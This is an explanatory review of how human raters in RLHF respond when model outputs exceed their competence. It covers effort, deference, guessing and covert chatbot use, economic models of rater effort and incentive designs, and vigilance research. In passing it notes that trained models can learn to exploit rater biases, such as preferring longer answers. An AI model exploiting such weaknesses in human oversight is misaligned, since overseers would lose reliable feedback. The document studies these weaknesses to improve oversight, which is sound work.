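# Do human raters stop trying when AI outputs exceed their competence? Effort, deference and guessing in human feedback

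## How human ratings are used, and what can go wrong when the rater knows less than the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of model outputs. A company pays raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers, to compare a model's outputs. It then trains a second model to predict which outputs the raters would prefer, and trains the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Companies also use raters to test finished models.

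The method needs raters who can tell the better output from the worse. Nearly anyone could do this for some of its early tasks, such as judging whether a simulated robot had done a backflip. Models in late 2026 write legal analysis, software and mathematics that many raters cannot check, and how raters respond is an open question. Some presumably work as hard as before and get it wrong. Others may stop trying, trust the model, pick at random or paste the task into a chatbot. When a rater picks the wrong answer, the company sees the same click whatever the reason.

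### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and a rater compares two answers. Answer A is four confident paragraphs long and cites a statute. Answer B is shorter and says it depends on the length of the tenancy and the state of the walls at the start. The rater clicks on A. The company records that click as a preference label, which has an effect once it is pooled with thousands of others.

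*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine outputs, so a single ranking could provide up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives an output a higher score if raters would be more likely to prefer it. In the last stage, the model answered prompts from a separate set of 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the model to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This last set of prompts had no human labels, so the raters' mistakes affected this stage through the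 reward model.

The step from clicks to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already applied to simulated robots and Atari games:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two outputs, and the prediction depends only on the difference between them. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 0 gives 50%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

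Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from the recorded choices, by searching for rewards that make those choices most probable. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1. If they split evenly, the difference is 0, which treats the two outputs as equally good. But raters who had no idea which was better would also split evenly, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

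Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, which excluded the pair from the data. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, but that rule is better suited to unclear prompts than to answers the labeler doesn't know enough to judge.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance, the same for every pair, that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward. But a rater who knows too little to judge well will make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. Those mistakes may also consistently favor one kind of answer, such as the longer one, in which case the trained model can learn to write longer answers.

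### The competence gap

RLHF is appealing partly because judging an output is usually easier than producing one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) compares the move from demonstrating good behavior to evaluating it to the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The paper adds that some AI outputs will also be too hard for a person to verify. Its examples include a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check.

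The competence gap is the difference between what a task requires of a judge and what the rater can assess, even with full effort. A rater who could settle the deposit question by reading one web page, but doesn't bother, therefore has no competence gap on that task.

Raters now commonly know less than the models they rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during prerelease testing. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 64.7% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, using tools such as web search. Scoring the exam takes no expertise because it has an answer key. Raters have no key when they meet a similar question in a preference task, and no single person has the training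 to check answers in all of the exam's subjects.

Simple outputs can be hard to rate too. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and asked them whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The raters could search the web. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The researchers had screened participants for general competence but not for skill in checking facts.

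These raters missed about one sentence in four, spending a little under two and a half minutes per sentence, and we cannot tell why from the accuracy figures alone. The misses include some admissions of uncertainty, because raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", which the instructions discouraged and the researchers scored as incorrect.

The gap is uneven, though. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four closely related prompts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds areas where Fable 5.2 falls well behind people, but judges that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes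 them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a rater to spot.

The same unevenness appeared within the fact-checking task. Jain and colleagues found that the human majority did better than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, 71.3% against 60.5%. A human rater may judge one item better than the AI and be unable to judge the next, without any sign of which is which.

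### Five routes to the same bad label

In the example of the tenant's deposit, if the statute in answer A covers only commercial leases, then A is wrong and B is right, but the rater clicked on A. This could have happened in at least five ways.

Perhaps the rater looked up the statute, struggled through it, missed the limitation and chose A because it seemed more thorough. This is inability despite effort, which happens when a conscientious rater knows too little to judge the answers.

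Perhaps the rater could have found the limitation in five minutes but spent only twenty seconds on the pair. This is reduced effort, or disengagement. It often takes the form of satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

A third rater might have felt sure that the model knows more law than a layperson and accepted the citation without checking it. This is deference, in which the rater relies on the source's apparent competence instead of checking.

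A rater who guesses has no view and clicks on, say, the left-hand answer to get to the next task, so the label carries no information about which answer is better.

The rater might instead have pasted both answers into a chatbot and copied its verdict, in which case the company has paid a human for an AI's judgment.

Reduced effort, deference and guessing overlap. A rater can end up guessing after trying and failing to judge an output, or without trying at all. Deference saves effort and can be reasonable. Jain and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that overreliance (following an AI when it is wrong) often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. Repeated failure can also reduce effort, because a rater who keeps failing to tell good outputs from bad ones has less and less reason to look closely. The main question is whether raters do stop looking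 closely in practice.

Researchers can use four fairly cheap methods to distinguish the causes. They can record how long a rater spends, mix in gold questions (tasks whose correct answer they already know), show the same pair again later, and offer more pay for accurate answers to see what changes. The table shows what one would expect to see under each cause, though real raters' behavior will be less clear-cut.

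| Cause | Time spent | Gold questions | Same pair again | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability despite effort | Long, often longer on hard pairs | Passes easy ones, fails hard ones | Often the same answer, if a surface feature decides it | More time, little gain in accuracy |
| Reduced effort | Short for the task, or shrinking over a session | Misses even some easy ones | Answers vary or follow a habit | More time and better accuracy |
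| Deference | Usually short | Right when the trusted source is right, wrong when it is wrong | Same answer, unless the source changes | More checking, if the rater is able to check |
| Guessing | Anything | Near chance | A different answer about half the time | Helps only if the rater could have known |
| Handing the task to another AI | Short, or oddly uniform | Errors resemble the AI's errors | Tracks the AI's answers | May only buy a better AI |

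Time spent is the easiest measure of effort to record, but it is also the easiest to misread. The contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which needn't mean they were careless, because the clips lasted only one or two seconds. It is more useful to compare a rater's time with what the task needs, or better still, with the same rater's time on easier tasks. A rater who slows down as the pairs get harder is probably trying, while one who speeds up has probably given up on the harder pairs.

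Gold questions measure accuracy, which does not by itself reveal effort. A rater who fails an easy gold question was probably not paying attention, but diligent and idle raters may both fail a hard one. Passing the easy ones is also weak evidence of effort, because a rater can work properly on whatever looks checkable and make little effort on the rest. Gold questions also require someone who knows the answer, and the competence gap makes such people scarce and slow. Jain and colleagues had their raters judge single sentences instead of whole responses partly because good reference labels were easier to collect that way.

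Repeated items can test raters without an answer key, which is useful when nobody is sure of the correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used repeats in an existing dataset of ratings and found one rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a model's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. No competence gap was involved, because the exchange contained nothing to check. The rater seems to have had no opinion and entered a number because the form required one. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so inattention cannot account for all of it. Repeated items miss consistent errors, such as always preferring the longer answer. When raters compare two outputs, swapping the order on the repeat at least catches a rater who always chooses the one on the left.

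Offering raters a bonus for accuracy comes closest to distinguishing those who aren't trying from those who try but can't judge the output. If the bonus raises both time spent and accuracy, the raters had not been trying hard enough. If they spend longer but do no better, they were probably at the limit of what they could assess. If neither changes, the result is ambiguous, because the bonus may have been too small or the raters may have concluded that trying would not help. A bonus also cannot rule out hidden use of AI, since raters can earn it by consulting a stronger chatbot. To detect this, researchers have to compare the labels with chatbots' answers or monitor copying and pasting.

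### Judging an output and checking a suggestion

So far, this section has covered raters who judge outputs without help. In other tasks, an AI has already given a verdict ("this sentence is inaccurate"), perhaps with reasons, and the rater accepts or overrules it. Jain and colleagues ran both kinds of task on similar material. Some raters worked unassisted and others saw various parts of an AI fact-checker's findings, which allows a direct comparison that most research designs do not.

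Most experiments on overreliance give people an AI suggestion, so the experimenter can count how often they follow it when it is wrong. In ordinary preference rating, when both outputs come from the same model, trusting that model gives the rater no way to choose between them. A rater who defers must then rely on something else, such as a more confident tone or a citation in one of the answers. When the rater instead judges whether a single output is accurate, trusting the model means marking it accurate. A high rate of overreliance on AI suggestions is therefore a fair warning about single-output ratings, but a much less direct one about pairwise choices.

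### What different kinds of evidence can show

- Economic models work out when effort is worth its cost to the rater. They can show that giving up would pay, under stated assumptions about wages and difficulty, but not that anyone gives up.
- Vigilance research studies people who watch over machines that are usually right. It can show whether attention fades when faults are rare, though a person watching a display has a different job from a person comparing two essays.
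- Experiments with AI suggestions measure deference well, because the experimenter controls when the AI is wrong.
- Experiments on outputs that are hard to verify come closest to the question, above all when they record time or checking behavior along with accuracy.
- Crowdwork studies observe people who work for money, and can test what pay and quality checks do to effort and how often workers quietly use AI.
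- Accounts from working raters and their employers can describe deadlines, instructions and assignments that no laboratory reproduces. They are poor evidence of how common anything is.
- Audits of preference data can find inconsistent or mistaken labels in data that developers have used. They seldom reveal whether the person behind a label was trying.
- Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI, a branch of what researchers call scalable oversight, can show whether help narrows the competence gap or gives the rater one more thing to defer to.

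## Economic models of when a rater will make an effort

Economists assume that raters weigh effort against its benefits. If looking up a statute takes five minutes, a self-interested rater will do it only if being right is worth more to them than the time. They have less reason to look it up when an AI has already offered a verdict, because they can accept the verdict and be right fairly often without the effort.

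### Working only when the machine is unsure

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically for recruiters who screen job applicants with an AI's help. A rater who decides whether an answer is accurate faces much the same choice. Each applicant is good (q = 1) with probability p and otherwise not (q = 0). The AI gives a signal s between 0 and 1, with density $a s^{a-1}$ for good applicants and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for the others, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, every signal is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the signal carries no information. As a grows, signals cluster near 1 for good applicants and near 0 for the rest.

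The recruiter sees the signal and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(q=1\mid s)=\frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1}+(1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

With p = 1/2 and a = 2, this posterior probability equals s, so a signal of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the applicant is good. A more precise machine makes the recruiter more certain. With a = 3, the same signal means a chance of almost 99%.

The recruiter gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The recruiter can either go with whichever side the machine favors or make an effort, which reveals the truth but reduces the payoff to 1 − C, where C is between 0 and 1/2. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. At C = 0.2, a recruiter who is already 85% sure skips the check, because the 15-point gain in accuracy would add only 0.15 to the expected payoff, while the effort would subtract 0.2.

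Dell’Acqua's main theorem is that a more precise machine can lead to worse joint decisions. Take p = 1/2 and C = 0.2. The posterior falls to 0.2 when the signal is

$$s^*=\frac{1}{1+4^{1/(a-1)}}$$

where 4 is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. The recruiter examines applicants whose signals lie between s* and 1 − s* and waves the rest through. A mistake then requires a signal that is both misleading and extreme, such as a good applicant with a signal below s*. That has probability $(s^*)^a$, the opposite mistake is equally likely for a bad applicant, and so the joint error rate is $(s^*)^a$ too.

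| Precision a | Machine alone is right | Cases examined | Errors among unexamined cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | none | 100% |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 14% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 10% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 5% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 1.3% | 98.8% |

As the machine improves, the recruiter leaves more cases unexamined, but a smaller share of those cases go wrong. Joint accuracy follows a U-shaped curve. It falls at first because the increase in unexamined cases outweighs the drop in the machine's error rate. Its lowest point is about 95.6%, with a machine that would be right 80% of the time alone. After that, the machine errs so rarely that skipping the check does little harm, and joint accuracy rises again.

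In this example the dip is under five percentage points, and the pair still beats the machine alone at every precision. The recruiter's payoff, after subtracting effort, rises with each row of the table, from 0.80 to 0.98. The loss falls on an employer who wants accuracy and doesn't have to make the effort.

Dell’Acqua also proves that distrust of the machine helps. A recruiter who underestimates it examines more cases, and in this model extra examination can only raise accuracy. This result depends entirely on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth.

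### When effort does not guarantee the right answer

The same assumption, that effort makes a rater perfectly accurate, rules out a competence gap. Dell'Acqua adopts it for simplicity and notes that if effort improved accuracy without perfecting it, the U would become a J. The assumption was false for the recruiters in the accompanying field experiment. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that they were right about 72% of the time without AI.

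Suppose, then, that a rater who makes an effort is right with probability h. Write m for the chance that the machine's favored side is right on the case at hand. Effort now pays only if

$$h-m>C$$

Combining the rater's and the machine's verdicts doesn't change the rule if their errors are independent, because the rater should follow the more reliable verdict when the two conflict. Since m is never below 1/2, a rater whose h is at or below 1/2 + C gains nothing from making an effort. With C at 0.2, a rater who would be right 70% of the time has no reason to work even when the machine is useless. A rater with h = 0.9 works on some cases, and joint accuracy follows the J-shaped curve, starting at 90% with a useless machine, falling to 87% at a = 2, then rising to 92% at a = 3 and 98% at a = 5.

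C is the cost of effort divided by the value of being right, so doubling the reward for a right answer halves C but leaves h and m unchanged. A larger reward can therefore restore effort in a rater who could judge the output but finds it too tedious. It can't make effort worthwhile for a rater whose best judgment is no better than the machine's, because h − m is then zero or negative and there is no gain in accuracy to reward. Harder outputs are likely to raise C, because they take longer to check, and to lower h, because the rater is less likely to be right after checking them.

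In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI rater was right more often than the average unassisted rater. Deference would have been sensible for the average rater, who would have scored better by copying all the AI's verdicts than by judging alone.

Copying a machine can make each rater more accurate but the labels less useful to the company. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. With fifteen raters, the figure is about 95%. If they all copy a machine that is right 80% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many raters there are. If the company already has the machine's verdicts, the labels add no information, and the raters' unanimity may be mistaken for independent agreement. Real raters' errors overlap, so the loss is smaller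 than this arithmetic suggests. Majority voting raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by only five or six points.

Some of this can apply even when nobody shows the rater an AI verdict. In a single-output task with C = 0.2, a rater who believes that the chatbot is right 95% of the time does best by marking every answer accurate without reading it. In a pairwise comparison, a first impression might serve as the signal.

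*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the rule. In an online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. They behaved as if h were higher than it was, which would keep some people working when the formula implies they would stop. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases added almost nothing.

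### Who has the last word

Effort also depends on whether anyone will act on what the rater finds. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an employer who must give the final decision to either a worker or an AI. There are several possible projects, which nobody can tell apart at first. The worker discovers their values with probability e, and the effort this takes rises ever more steeply with e. The AI discovers them with probability E, without effort. The worker and employer prefer different projects. The worker gains b from their own favorite and βb from the employer's, where β is at most 1.

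If the AI has authority, the worker's discoveries matter only when the AI finds nothing, so the marginal value of effort to the worker is (1 − E)b. If the worker has authority, their discoveries always count, but they can fall back on the AI's recommendation, so the marginal value is (1 − Eβ)b, which is at least as high. Suppose effort e costs e²/2, b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time (E = 0.8) and β is one half. The worker then chooses an effort of 0.2 under the AI's authority and 0.6 under their own.

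A worker who has the final decision will sometimes pick a project that suits the worker better than the employer. If the worker's favorite project gives the employer only a fraction α of the best project's value, and the AI's success rate E is at least α, the employer should always let the AI decide. When the worker's and employer's interests are closer, the worker's extra effort can make it better to let the worker decide.

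In both arrangements effort falls as the AI gets better, and Athey and colleagues show that an employer may therefore want a worse AI than engineers could build. With the cost function above, an AI in charge and perfectly aligned interests, the employer gets the full value of the best project with no AI, 75% of it with an AI that succeeds half the time, and the full value again only with a perfect AI. The employer's payoff is therefore another U-shaped curve, though the set-up is quite different. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased toward projects the worker dislikes so that the worker will make an effort to keep it from choosing.

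These workers care which project wins. But a rater who compares two answers about a tenant's deposit gains nothing if A beats B, so authority alone is unlikely to motivate them much. Raters might still be discouraged if they know that an automated judge will overrule their label, or that the company will pool it with thousands of others.

### Paying for accuracy when the AI is nearly always right

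If a rater has no stake in the outcome, the company can create one by paying for right answers. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that this gets more expensive as the AI gets better. In their model, an AI first labels each item and is wrong with probability p. The rater can then submit the AI's label unchanged, or make an effort e and catch any error with probability q(e).

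Suppose the company pays R for each correct label, q(e) = e, and effort costs the rater e²/2. If the AI errs with probability p, effort raises the chance of a correct label by only pe, because there is usually nothing to correct, so the rater chooses e = Rp. An effort of 0.5 costs the rater 0.125, but to get it the company must pay 5 per correct label if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1% of the time and 500 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

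Cleverer payment formulas offer only limited help. Yin and colleagues show that if pay is linear in the number of correct labels, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For any rule that depends only on which labels were correct, and never pays less when more are correct, the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly. The result covers random spot checks, ordinary gold questions and payment for agreeing with other raters. Pay must rise because idle and diligent raters leave nearly the same record. Over 100 labels with a 1% error rate, an idle rater submits one mistake on average, and a rater who catches half the errors submits half a mistake.

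Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier called this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists what a rational manager might do about it, such as relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It adds that oversight costs less when people can tell in advance where an AI is likely to fail.

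Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. On a small share ρ of items, called sentinel tasks, the company shows the rater an AI label it knows to be wrong and pays a bonus b for correcting it. In the same example, effort becomes ρb, regardless of the AI's natural error rate. With sentinels on 5% of items and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the company pays out an average of 0.25 per item. When the AI gets an ordinary gold question right, raters can earn the reward without checking its label, but they have to check a sentinel task to earn the bonus.

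Companies could make sentinels by corrupting good AI outputs or by reusing old mistakes that people have since corrected. Both methods, like gold questions, require someone to know the right answer. Yin and colleagues also assume that a rater who makes full effort catches every AI error, so their raters have no competence gap. In their experiments on survey and protein data, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80%. The raters were simulated, so the experiments don't show how real raters would respond to planted errors.

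### Paying for care when there is no answer key

Preference labels often have no right answer to check against, since two careful people can disagree about which reply is more helpful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this case. On each pair, the rater is careful with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater prefers the first output with the same probability as the general population. The company wants η to be high but can't observe it, and has two ways to estimate it.

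Under expert-based monitoring, an expert labels some of the same pairs as the rater, and the company counts how often they agree. Suppose opinion on every pair splits 70 to 30, among experts as well as raters. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 pairs to judge one rater reliably, even with a test that used the true preference probabilities. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

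Self-consistency monitoring instead shows a rater some pairs twice. A rater who flips a coin gives the same label both times on half of them. A careful rater who would pick at random on only 2% of second looks gives the same label 99% of the time, however divided the public is. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of pairs, with a 5% risk of error either way. On the 70-to-30 pairs, it would need roughly 10,000 comparisons with an expert, or about 50 repeated pairs.

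Liu and colleagues then ask what a company loses by basing pay on such checks instead of on care itself. The loss arises because luck affects the results, and a rater who dislikes risk wants extra money to accept an uncertain wage. If pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of checks. If the rater gets a single bonus for passing a threshold, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay and to about 44% with a bonus. In earlier theory, the bonus was the better choice for workers who choose among a few distinct levels of effort, but when effort can take any value, no contract makes the loss shrink faster than 1/n. If the rater is indifferent to risk, there is no loss, provided the company can set any payments it likes, including taking money back after a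 bad result.

The proofs assume that a careless rater always chooses at random, and this assumption matters a great deal when pay depends on the result. A contract that pays for consistency would pay a rater who always picks the longer answer slightly more than a careful rater who occasionally changes their mind. The company could check for this habit directly, but only if it anticipated it.

The model also has no competence gap, because a careful label is by definition a faithful draw from what people prefer. If nobody can tell which of two proofs is valid, opinion may split evenly, and a careful label is then a coin flip. Whether the rater agrees with an expert who can't tell either is then no evidence of effort. If people instead tend to prefer the more confidently written proof, careful raters will report that preference.

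### Paying for what a chatbot could not supply

A rater who copies a chatbot can pass checks on agreement, and often on consistency. Paying raters to agree with each other rewards this copying if many of them use the same chatbot, since their labels will match closely. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that gives credit only for information beyond what a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would have provided.

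The starting point is peer prediction, a family of methods that score raters against each other without an answer key. An existing version adds credit when two raters agree on the same question and subtracts credit when their answers to different questions agree. If 95% of comments are harmless, a rater who marks everything harmless agrees with a peer very often, but does so just as often across different comments as on the same one, so the credit and the penalty cancel.

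Zhang and colleagues add a step in which the company gets an LLM to label the questions, sorts them by the LLM's answer and calculates the scores separately within each group. Suppose that A is better in 80% of the pairs where the LLM preferred A, and that two careful raters each judge correctly 90% of the time. They agree on the same pair 82% of the time and across different pairs about 62% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.20. A rater who copied the LLM answered A throughout this group, so they agree with a careful peer equally often on the same pair and on different pairs, and score zero.

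The guarantee holds against raters who work honestly on some questions and copy or answer at random on the others. It requires that, within the groups, careful people's labels be more closely related to each other than an LLM's labels are to people's, or to another copy of the LLM's. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement with five LLMs on labels of offensive comments and on preference data, and it generally held if the company used the same LLM as the cheaters. A stronger guarantee, which would also cover a rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the LLM's, needs conditions that failed on the same data.

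They next replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly repeated the most common label. On 10,461 preference comparisons, the new score ranked a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best of four rival methods and 50% for chance. On the three kinds of offensive-content label, its advantage over the best rival was only one or two percentage points. Older methods also worked well when there were few LLM copiers, because a few cheaters' answers differ noticeably from the majority's.

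The test treats all the original raters as honest, though some may not have been, and GPT-4 is far behind the chatbots a rater could use in late 2026. With a stronger LLM, the reward for effort could almost disappear, much as it does when a company pays for accuracy. If the LLM were right in 99% of the pairs where it preferred A, the two careful raters would be as good as before, but their score would drop from 0.20 to about 0.01 because they would have little left to add. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if LLMs come to surpass people, the method could reward people for shared mistakes. For example, two raters who both favor longer answers will agree with each other in ways that the LLM's labels don't explain.

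### What real rating work may lack

All these models assume that the rater cares about being right, usually because pay depends on it. A rater on a flat rate per task earns no more for a correct label, and one who cared only about that pay would never check anything. Some raters plainly do check, so they must have other motives, such as pride, interest in the task or fear of losing the account. Nobody has measured these motives for preference rating, so using the models to predict how much effort raters make would be rash. The models seem more trustworthy on the direction of change. They predict that effort should fall as the machine becomes more reliable and as the rater's own judgment becomes less reliable.

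The models also assume that raters are well informed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters know the machine's precision, and the raters in the model by Yin and colleagues know both the AI's error rate and how well their own effort detects errors. People who rate a new AI model may not have these figures, and they can't learn them from experience if nobody later reveals the right answers. They have to rely on impressions, and a fluent answer to an unfamiliar question may badly mislead them about m.

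The rule of working only when the machine is unsure also assumes that the rater can tell without effort which cases are doubtful. A recruiter with a score on the screen can do this, but a rater comparing two long legal answers may have to read both closely, and know some law, before anything looks doubtful. By then the rater has already done most of the work, and one who expects to find nothing may decide before starting that close reading isn't worth the effort.

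Finally, the models mostly treat ability as fixed. Raters who check difficult answers and find out whether they were right may get better at it, which raises h and makes effort more worthwhile on the next batch. If one of two equally able raters does this and the other defers from the beginning, and so gets no practice, their abilities could differ widely after a few months. A company that first compared them at that point might mistake the difference for one in talent.

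## Vigilance research: attention and motivation when a machine is usually right

The economic models treat effort as a choice that raters make by weighing it against the benefits. Psychologists have spent more than 75 years studying people whose attention slips even when they intend to stay alert, such as those who watch radar screens, search X-ray images or supervise automated systems. Like a rater checking a good model's outputs, these people must notice rare problems when nearly everything they see is fine.

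### Two hours in front of a clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He devised a test in which people watch a clock hand and report its rare, irregular double jumps. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Researchers still use the test. For *Body mass index (BMI) and forensic autopsy*, staff took a five-minute version before and after each autopsy.

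In studies published from 1948 on, Mackworth found that people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Almost anyone can see a clock hand jump, so Mackworth's watchers were missing signals they were competent to detect.

Detections can fall for two reasons, which researchers began to separate in the early 1960s using signal detection theory (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Applied to rating, the theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how suspicious it is. Suppose these impressions average 0 for sound outputs and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the rater's sensitivity, written d′. The rater flags any output whose impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. With a criterion of 1,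 the rater misses 16% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones.

If the distance shrinks to 1 and the threshold stays the same, the rater misses half the faults. If the distance stays at 2 but the threshold rises to 1.5, the rater misses 31% of the faults and wrongly flags only 7% of the sound outputs. The first change is a loss of sensitivity, meaning that faulty and sound outputs have started to look alike, while the second means only that the rater has become more reluctant to flag anything.

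Psychologists still dispute how much each contributes to the vigilance decrement. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a recent analysis by McCarley and colleagues, who found changes in the threshold and in the rates of guesses and lapses (moments when the watcher would miss even an obvious signal), but no change in sensitivity. If that analysis is right, people who have watched for a long time can still tell a signal from noise when they are paying attention, but they pay attention less of the time.

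### Why attention fades

Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the vigilance decrement. The main theories have quite different implications for a rater who sees few errors.

*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls resource depletion the predominant account of why vigilance declines. On this account, vigilance is hard work, and attention draws on a limited pool of resources that people can't continuously refill. If that is right, raters should get worse over a shift, and sooner when the outputs are demanding, and rest should help them more than extra pay.

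Other researchers blame mind-wandering. In one version, the rater still has the mental resources for the task but gradually loses control over where they go, so thoughts drift to things like dinner. If that is right, long runs of flawless outputs should be especially risky, even if each output is easy to check, and more varied work should help.

Opportunity-cost theories are the closest to the economic models. They hold that people keep comparing the value of the task with the value of whatever else they could be thinking about. A rater who has found no errors in an hour has learned that checking is rarely worthwhile, so their attention drifts. A bonus or a more interesting batch should restore it, even late in the day.

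Recent experiments suggest that motivation plays a large role. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, in which greater motivation and interest slowed both the rise in mind-wandering and media multitasking and the decline in performance. A simple depletion account doesn't easily explain that result, because interest shouldn't restore a depleted resource. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that periodic feedback also helped, to an extent that depended on people's cognitive ability. But Mackworth's motivated watchers made mistakes too, so fading attention doesn't show that a rater doesn't care.

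### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of the images. Searchers missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

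*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

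A higher threshold can be perfectly sensible. If a share p of outputs are faulty, and the rater minds a missed fault exactly as much as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes mistakes is

$$x^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With d′ = 2, this gives the following results.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Best threshold | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
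| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

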